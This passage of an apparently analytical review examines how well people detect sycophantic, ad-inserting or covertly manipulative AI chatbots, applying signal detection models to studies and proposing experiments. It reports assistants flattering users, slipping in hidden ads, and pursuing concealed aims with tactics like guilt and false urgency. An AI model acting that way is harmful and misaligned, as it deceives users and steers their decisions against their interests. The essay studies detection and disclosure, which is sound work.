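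The students' ratings also showed more than the interviews did. They rated the two chatbots similarly for helpfulness and reliability, but rated the ordinary one significantly higher for suggesting alternative ideas. They also thought they had improved the program more with the ordinary chatbot.

The chatbots were easier to tell apart when their answers were side by side. Before the main study, Bo and colleagues asked an outside machine-learning expert to compare the chatbots' answers to a small sample of questions containing misconceptions. The expert judged the sycophantic chatbot's answer more validating in 77 percent of comparisons, the other chatbot's in 3 percent, and the two equal in the rest. The expert knew what to look for and saw both answers at once, while the students were working on a difficult task and used the chatbots one after the other on different programs.

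The study did not measure false alarms. Doing so would require some students to use the same chatbot twice, because the change of program alone might make one session feel more agreeable. Bo and colleagues could also have told students that one chatbot agreed too readily and asked which it was. If the seven who noticed had answered correctly and the other 17 had guessed, about 65 percent would have been right, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.5. The real score could have been higher, since people who report no difference sometimes guess better than chance.

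### Noticing a product without noticing an advertisement

People can notice the products an assistant promotes without realizing that they are ads. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) told 179 people that they were assessing a chatbot's personality. One group used a chatbot without ads. For the other two groups, the system chose a product related to each conversation topic and instructed the model to work it subtly into its answers. One of these groups also saw a small "Sponsored" link under any answer that contained an ad.

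Participants used the chatbot for everyday tasks, such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter. It advertised products 7.9 times per conversation on average. In the groups that saw ads, between 67 and 88 percent of people noticed products or brands, depending on the model and whether the ads had labels, but fewer recognized them as advertising. One participant noticed that the chatbot had put Marvel into a story, but thought the mention was relevant and didn't see it as promotion. Ordinary chatbots also mention brands, so a brand name alone is weak evidence of an ad.

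About half of the study's participants who saw labeled ads missed them. Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, an article for general readers, say that these people did not notice "advertising language" in the responses. But the original paper's results tie the figure to the "Sponsored" link. Someone could overlook a small link and still suspect that the chatbot was selling something, so the figure measures how visible the label was rather than how well people detect steering.

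About 35 percent of all participants, including those who had seen no ads, felt able to tell when a chatbot was advertising. Such self-reports are weak evidence of how well people would detect ads in a test.

The design could provide better evidence than either figure. The researchers did not mention advertising until near the end, when they asked participants in every group to rate statements about whether the chatbot had been advertising to them or trying to manipulate them. Ratings from the group without ads can give a false-alarm rate. Because participants answered on a scale, the ratings could also yield an ROC curve.

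The system has a setting for how often ads appear, which would be a convenient way to vary the steering dose. Tang and colleagues kept it at the maximum, so the chatbot advertised whenever the product was even slightly relevant. Running the experiment at several frequencies would show how suspicion grows as ads become more common.

### When almost nobody raises a false alarm

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) included a neutral assistant, so it measures false alarms directly. Its 233 participants played someone facing either purchasing decisions or emotional problems. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. For a fitness tracker, the harmful options were a suspiciously cheap product sold only by pre-order, one over the buyer's budget, and one with a costly subscription.

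Participants rated the four options, discussed them with an assistant for at least ten turns, and rated them again. The neutral assistant had instructions to help the user. A second had the hidden aim of steering the user toward a particular harmful option, and its instructions awarded it points for doing so. A third had the same aim and a list of manipulative tactics, such as flattery, guilt and false urgency.

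| Outcome | Neutral assistant | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and list of tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: decisions that shifted to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: people who mentioned signs of influence | 0 of 40 | 5 of 38 | 11 of 38 |
| Emotional problems: decisions that shifted to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: people who mentioned signs of influence | 1 of 39 | 3 of 37 | 4 of 41 |

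The researchers asked participants for their overall impressions and counted the answers that mentioned an ulterior motive. They did not ask directly whether the assistant had one, so participants probably mentioned it only if they strongly suspected it.

For purchases, 13 percent of people noticed the assistant with a hidden aim, compared with the 22 percent who reported bias in the book experiment. The estimate of d′ is still higher for purchases, at about 1.2 after the standard correction for a rate of zero, because nobody in the neutral group raised a false alarm. For the assistant with a list of tactics, d′ is about 1.7. Both estimates are fragile. If one of the 40 people in the neutral group had mentioned a hidden motive, the first would be about 0.7.

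Values are lower in the emotional scenarios, about 0.5 for both manipulative assistants. This may be because participants in the purchasing scenarios had read the buyer's budget and requirements, and could see that the assistant was recommending something too expensive. Participants had no comparable standard for judging advice about a quarrel with a friend.

The list of tactics did not make the assistant more persuasive, but it may have made its steering easier to notice for purchases. The difference between 5 and 11 people is not statistically significant, so it could be chance. If it is real, two assistants can have equal influence but differ in how noticeable they are, and a single scale based on influence would not show that difference.

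Sabour and colleagues also infer that most participants were unaware of the manipulation, because most called the manipulative assistants helpful. In purchase decisions, 87 percent called the assistant with a hidden aim helpful and 79 percent called the one with tactics helpful, compared with 97.5 percent for the neutral assistant. Like satisfaction ratings, helpfulness ratings are weak evidence about noticing.

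### Why none of these studies gives a threshold

Each experiment has some of the ingredients for estimating a threshold, but none has them all.

| Study | Measure of noticing | Unslanted control | More than one dose | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* | Yes/no question about bias | No, every condition promoted sponsored books | Two strengths of persuasion, from separate experiments | Only a rough substitute, from placement |
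| Bo and colleagues | Interview question about differences | A less sycophantic chatbot, with no guarantee of zero sycophancy | No | No measure, because nobody used the same chatbot twice |
| Tang and colleagues | Open questions, then ratings of advertising and manipulation | Yes, a chatbot without ads | No, one frequency of ads | The group without ads can supply a rate |
| Sabour and colleagues | Unprompted comments | Yes, though the neutral assistant may have had biases of its own | Two manipulative versions with about equal influence | 0 of 40 for purchases, 1 of 39 for emotional problems |

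None of the four studies fits a psychometric function to people's reports or has enough doses on one scale to do so. Kirk and colleagues did vary their steering vector in graded steps, but asked people how warm or relationship-seeking the replies seemed, rather than whether they had noticed any steering.

The missing experiment wouldn't need an unusually large sample. The 2,012 people in the book experiment could be split into five groups of about 400, one with an even-handed assistant and four with increasingly slanted ones. If d′ rose steadily from 0 in the first group to 2 in the last, and about 10 percent of people reported bias when there was none, a rough calculation suggests that the experiment could estimate the amount of slant at which d′ reaches 1 to within about 10 percent. Producing the strongest slant would be harder, because even when models were instructed to push sponsored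 books strongly, more than three-quarters of the people who used them didn't report it.

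## How trust and agreement change what users notice

Some of the book buyers who reported no bias may have been reluctant to say "yes", and signal detection theory can correct for that reluctance. Others may have trusted the assistant, which is harder to correct for because trust can change what people perceive as well as what they report.

A shopper who trusts an assistant may skim its comparison of headphones A and B, read it closely but take the extra praise for B as a fair summary, or notice the extra praise and give the assistant the benefit of the doubt. Each possibility violates a different assumption of the method.

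| What trust can change | Assumption it breaks | Likely effect on the results |
|---|---|---|
| How closely someone reads | A reader's sensitivity stays the same throughout | A shallower curve and more lapses |
| What sounds neutral | Zero dose sounds neutral to every reader | A PSE on the reader's own side |
| Whether someone reports a slant they saw | The reader has one criterion for honest and slanted answers | Too few reports at high doses |

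Trust, like ordinary response bias, affects the criterion. But ordinary response bias usually exists before the experiment and doesn't depend on the dose of steering, whereas trust can, because people tend to trust an assistant that agrees with them.

### When steering raises trust

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that took one of these positions. Participants trusted the approving replies 6 to 9 percent more and rated them as better. In a 2025 preprint of the same research, Cheng and colleagues reported that people described the approving chatbot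 as "objective" or "fair" about as often as the disapproving one.

A simple extension of the signal detection model shows how this could distort a threshold. Suppose each unit of slant raises a reader's average suspicion by g standard deviations, but also makes the reader more trusting and so raises the cut-off for saying "yes" by a. If k is the cut-off for an honest answer, then at dose s

hit rate = Φ(gs − k − as)

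false-alarm rate = Φ(−k)

measured d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) = (g − a)s

The reader's true d′ is gs. With g = 0.5 and a = 0.2, it reaches 1 at a dose of 2, but the measured d′ doesn't reach 1 until a dose of 3.3. Adding more honest conversations wouldn't help, because people apply a different cut-off in them. If a were larger than g, stronger slant would produce fewer reports.

Experimenters can reduce this problem by mixing honest and slanted answers within a session, so that any trust the reader has built up applies to both. They can also compare yes/no results with results from forced choice, which has no cut-off. If forced choice gives a higher d′, and the gap widens with the dose, a rising cut-off is a likely cause. If agreement makes an answer sound fairer to a reader, this comparison would not reveal it, because that reader would also do worse in forced choice.

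Trust probably doesn't rise steadily with the dose, although the model assumes it does. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval, so their result may partly reflect dislike of being criticized. Naveed and Fain's participants rated the ordinary assistant and the more agreeable one about equally. They trusted a third assistant, which put accuracy ahead of agreement, less than the ordinary one, and found it less respectful and less satisfying. On this evidence, trust falls when an assistant agrees less than people are used to but rises little when it agrees more. An experiment with only two doses could therefore find a large effect of steering on trust or none, depending on the doses used.

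### How closely people read

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) lowered some participants' trust in ChatGPT, chosen at random, to see how it affected their behavior. The 2,144 American participants each held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control is beneficial. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning also linked the head of OpenAI to that party. ChatGPT then tried to change participants' minds over three rounds of conversation.

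People who read the strongest warning wrote more, argued more and changed their minds less than those who read none. Their agreement with the rejected belief moved by an average of 0.86 points on a five-point scale, 28 percent less than the 1.20 points without a warning. Writing more doesn't prove that they read more carefully, since they may have been looking only for points to rebut. But distrust clearly changed what they did during the conversation as well as their opinion of it afterward.

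If distrust makes people look harder for slant, trust may make them look less, and truth-default theory implies that many trusting users never look for it. Suppose the signs of slant are spread evenly through an answer and a trusting reader takes in only half of the answer. Because d′ grows with the square root of the evidence, a d′ of 0.95 would fall to 0.67. The reader's forced-choice score would then fall from 75 to 68 percent, even though neither the text nor the reader's ability had changed.

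In live conversations, a suspicious user who argues back gets different replies from a trusting user who says "thanks, that's helpful", so two people assigned to the same dose of steering may read quite different texts. Writing the answers in advance avoids this, but it also prevents users from testing the assistant as they might at home.

### Why a balanced answer may sound hostile

Political conversations give the clearest sign that agreement changes what sounds neutral. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with a chatbot that was told to validate their views, told to question them, or given no special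 instructions. A control group talked to a chatbot about cats and dogs. The second experiment extended the test to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare, and the third used models from three companies.

Participants saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the questioning ones as highly biased. But *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating chatbots made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised people's certainty by 4.04 points. The third experiment suggested that one-sided facts caused most of the change in attitudes, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. Readers may find it especially hard to notice that a selection of true facts is slanted when every fact supports what they already think.

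*The Media Bias Taxonomy* (2023) reviews a similar effect in news coverage, the hostile media phenomenon, in which people see coverage as biased against their side whatever its actual position. The effect is stronger in people with more extreme party loyalties. If assistants provoke the same reaction, a reader's PSE should lie on the reader's own side, and further from balance when the reader's opinion is stronger.

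A simple model turns this into a number. Let P be the reader's own position on the scale of lean, and suppose the reader judges answers from a reference point that lies a fraction w of the way from true balance to P. An answer with lean x then seems to lean by

perceived lean = x − wP

An answer sounds neutral when x = wP, which is the PSE. A rent control supporter with P = 2 and w = 0.25 would have a PSE of 0.5, so a balanced answer would seem to lean half a unit against them. If the noise in their perception has a standard deviation of 1, they would call the balanced answer hostile 69 percent of the time. An opponent with P = −2 would call the same answer hostile just as often.

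The results on gun control fit this model but don't establish it. The questioning chatbots may have been further from neutral than the validating ones, in which case people were partly right to see them as more biased. Participants may also have used "biased" to mean "disagrees with me", or rated a chatbot leniently because they had enjoyed talking to it. The experiments also tested too few levels of slant to locate a midpoint.

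A signed comparison could locate it. The experimenter would ask supporters and opponents of rent control to read the same answers and say whether each one favors rent control or opposes it. Let z be the error in the experimenter's zero, which is never certain for political text, and let δ be the shift toward the reader's own side. Then

supporters' PSE = z + δ

opponents' PSE = z − δ

δ is half the difference between the two PSEs, and z is their midpoint. If the PSE were 0.8 for supporters and −0.2 for opponents, δ would be 0.5 and z would be 0.3. The experimenter could therefore measure the shift without first finding a perfectly balanced answer. If one side shifted more than the other, half the difference would still give the average shift, but the midpoint would no longer be the true zero.

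If PSEs vary as much as the earlier 70-reader design assumed, a test with 35 supporters and 35 opponents making 21 judgments each could estimate the difference between the groups to within about half a unit, which is enough to detect the one-unit difference in the example. The experimenter should ask for people's opinions in an earlier session, so that the question doesn't remind them which side they are on. Some trials should also be the paired comparisons used to detect a rule for answering when unsure, because such a rule could produce the same two PSEs.

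Supporters and opponents may differ in other ways, such as how much they know about housing. For a stronger test, the experimenter could randomly assign people to use either an agreeable or a balanced assistant for a week and measure everyone's PSE before and after, as in the adaptation experiment with walkers.

The prediction may fail for personal advice. Cheng and colleagues tried including neutral replies about people's conflicts, but found that people often took them as approval. Someone who describes a quarrel and asks what to do next may reasonably take a lack of criticism as acceptance. A reply might therefore have to be slightly critical to sound neutral, which would put the PSE on the opposite side from the one predicted for politics.

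### How users check for themselves

Some people get around these limits by looking beyond a single answer. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* draws on 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. Some users had learned to distrust stock phrases such as "absolutely phenomenal question". Others compared the assistant's answers with books, web searches, rival systems or older versions of the same model. Some asked the same question in several ways to see whether the answer changed with the wording, and some pretended to be a different person.

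Ordinary use gives people one answer, while a forced-choice test gives them two to compare. Users can get a second answer from another source, but asking the assistant again while pretending to hold the opposite view can work even better. Suppose an assistant shifts its answer by s toward the views of whoever is asking. A rent control supporter who asks once as a supporter and once as an opponent gets two answers that differ by 2s. The assistant's usual lean and the reader's own idea of what is neutral affect both answers equally, so they cancel out. If readers could pick out a slanted answer 75 percent of the time when it appeared next to an honest one, they could tell which of these two answers was friendlier to rent control 91 percent of the time.

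Testing the assistant with an invented person reveals a slant only if the slant depends on who is asking. An assistant that favors headphones B for every customer would recommend B to any invented person too. Checking a rival system might reveal that slant, unless the rival also favors B.

The Reddit posts also can't show how often users miss sycophancy, because the researchers searched for words connected with it, and people who noticed nothing had no reason to write about it. Users who trust their assistant are also the least likely to run a check, so they miss evidence that might have changed their minds.

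### Whether noticing protects people

Interest in a threshold often rests on the assumption that people can resist steering once they notice it. Warning labels are one way to test this. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to talk with a sycophantic chatbot for eight turns about a real conflict. One group saw no label, and another saw a banner saying only that the chatbot was AI. A third saw the added warning "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The fourth saw that warning and a statement that such behavior harms relationships and well-being.

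| Effect compared with no label, in standard deviations | Warning about sycophancy | Warning about sycophancy and its harms |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's integrity | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its competence | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 (−0.19 to +0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to +0.02) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | +0.06 (−0.05 to +0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to +0.09) |

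The figures in brackets are 95 percent confidence intervals. The AI-only banner had no significant effect on any measure. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the warnings changed how people saw the chatbot but did not reliably reduce its influence.

These results don't show that the influence was unchanged. Ibrahim and colleagues decided before the study that 0.15 was the smallest effect that would matter, and both intervals for participants' belief that they were in the right include larger effects. The estimated effect on this belief is also nearly as large as the effect on perceived objectivity, so the experiment can't show that only perceived objectivity changed.

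There is better evidence that the warnings removed a larger share of sycophancy's effect on trust than of its effect on users' belief that they were in the right. Cheng and colleagues' live experiment used the same kind of chatbot and many of the same questions. Standard deviations estimated from its confidence intervals suggest that approval raised trust by about 0.3 standard deviations compared with disapproval, and raised the belief by about 0.6. If so, the warnings removed between a third and two-thirds of the added trust, but only about an eighth of the effect on the belief, and probably no more than a third. This comparison is rough because it combines two experiments and a neutral chatbot would be a fairer baseline than a disapproving one.

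Other experiments found the same kind of gap. Cheng and colleagues told some readers that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Readers trusted the supposed AI less but were influenced just as much. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, warning buyers and labeling sponsored books nearly doubled reports of bias but only slightly reduced the share of buyers who chose one.

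A more specific disclosure had a much larger effect. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. One group received no disclosure, and another saw a label saying the content was AI-generated. A third saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 with no disclosure, 13.1 with the label alone and 6.3 with the label and instructions.

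The AI label probably failed because it added no new information. At least 98 percent of people in every group knew they had been talking to an AI, and 29.5 percent of those who had seen no label remembered seeing one. People who read the instructions learned which way the chatbot would push them, and they rated the conversation as more manipulative and argued with the chatbot more.

Several differences could explain why this disclosure worked so much better than a warning about sycophancy. People were told what the chatbot would do, not just what it might do, and which direction it would push, so they knew which arguments to discount. The disclosure also concerned a campaign's views on public policy, whereas heeding a warning about sycophancy means doubting praise for one's own behavior, which people may have wanted to hear. Some of the Reddit users recognized that an assistant was too agreeable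 and valued it for that, especially if they were isolated or coping with trauma.

Half of the effect remained even with the full instructions. People who know how an assistant is steering them can still change their minds, sometimes because it has given them a good argument. A dose above the detection threshold may therefore still be harmful.

Resistance to persuasion isn't always a benefit. DiGiuseppe and Robison's chatbot was instructed to be truthful and argued for the consensus among economists, so the warning about political bias made people less likely to correct a mistake. Counting every drop in persuasion as protection would wrongly classify this result as a success.

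### Slant that people may already allow for

People might also correct for slant without reporting it. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) gave 1,500 participants ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then chatted with an ordinary AI model or one told to be more sycophantic, or decided without a chat.

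The ordinary model was sycophantic, giving 63 percent more arguments for the participant's initial leaning than against it. Its advice still brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, although most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed expected sycophantic advice to push such people further apart. On tasks with a correct answer, it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations compared with no chat. The more sycophantic model brought people's decisions together less, but it didn't push them apart compared with no chat. Participants also found it less useful and less enjoyable.

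Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some sycophancy and subtract it. If an assistant usually leans m units toward the user, an experienced user treats an answer with that lean as balanced evidence and is misled only by slant beyond m. People who used AI at least weekly came closer together than less frequent users, as this account predicts, although frequent users may differ in other ways. The advice may also have helped because it contained useful facts along with the flattery.

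Other theoretical work is less reassuring. In Batista and Griffiths' model, users assume the assistant's examples are a fair sample, so they don't correct for any bias in them. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to argue that long conversations can leave even perfectly rational users confident in outlandish beliefs. Conlon and Schwardmann's results don't rule out harm that builds up over weeks, because the decisions in their experiment were self-contained and participants had only a short chat about each one.

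If people do subtract the slant they expect, two users could have the same PSE for different reasons. A user who expects half a unit of agreement would have a PSE of 0.5, and so would the supporter who hears balanced answers as hostile. An answer that leans half a unit wouldn't mislead the first user, who discounts the lean, but the supporter would accept it as fair and might move further toward their own side. Because their judgments of slant would be identical, an experimenter would have to give each of them an answer at their own PSE and see whether it changed their opinion.

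### What to measure beside the threshold

The experimenter should therefore measure both behavior and detection at every dose. The behavior could be the share of people who choose the product a shopping assistant promotes, or what people write to the other person after getting advice about a conflict. In an exploratory analysis of such messages, Cheng and colleagues found that 75 percent of people who had read disapproving replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read approving ones. Plotting behavior and detection against the same doses would show how much the steering changes behavior at the detection threshold.

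To test whether noticing the slant protects people, the experimenter could tell a random half of the participants at each dose which way the assistant leans. Simply comparing people who noticed the slant with people who didn't is a poor test, because those who noticed may have been more skeptical from the start. With about 500 people in each group, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimated the effect of their disclosure to within 2.4 points out of 100. Matching that precision at four doses, with and without a disclosure, would take about 4,000 people.

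Experimenters also need to know what people thought beforehand, both to test whether the PSE lies on the reader's own side and to tell whether the assistant is agreeing with a person or trying to change their mind. When an assistant gives an answer that favors rent control, it is agreeing with supporters but trying to change opponents' minds, so averaging the two groups could hide opposite effects.

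Experimenters should measure trust before and after the conversation. Cheng and colleagues used a ten-item scale that separates trust in an assistant's integrity from trust in its competence. The first measurement could come days earlier, among unrelated questions, so that participants don't become suspicious. After the conversation, the experimenter should record the participant's choice, then ask about trust, and then about slant. Slant comes last because asking about it could lower the other two.

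Trust measured before the steering can help explain why one person notices a slant that another misses. Trust measured afterward is partly a result of the steering, so the analysis shouldn't adjust for it as if it were a fixed trait. If agreement makes people trust an assistant and that trust makes them miss its slant, adjusting for the later measurement would remove part of the effect the experiment is meant to measure.
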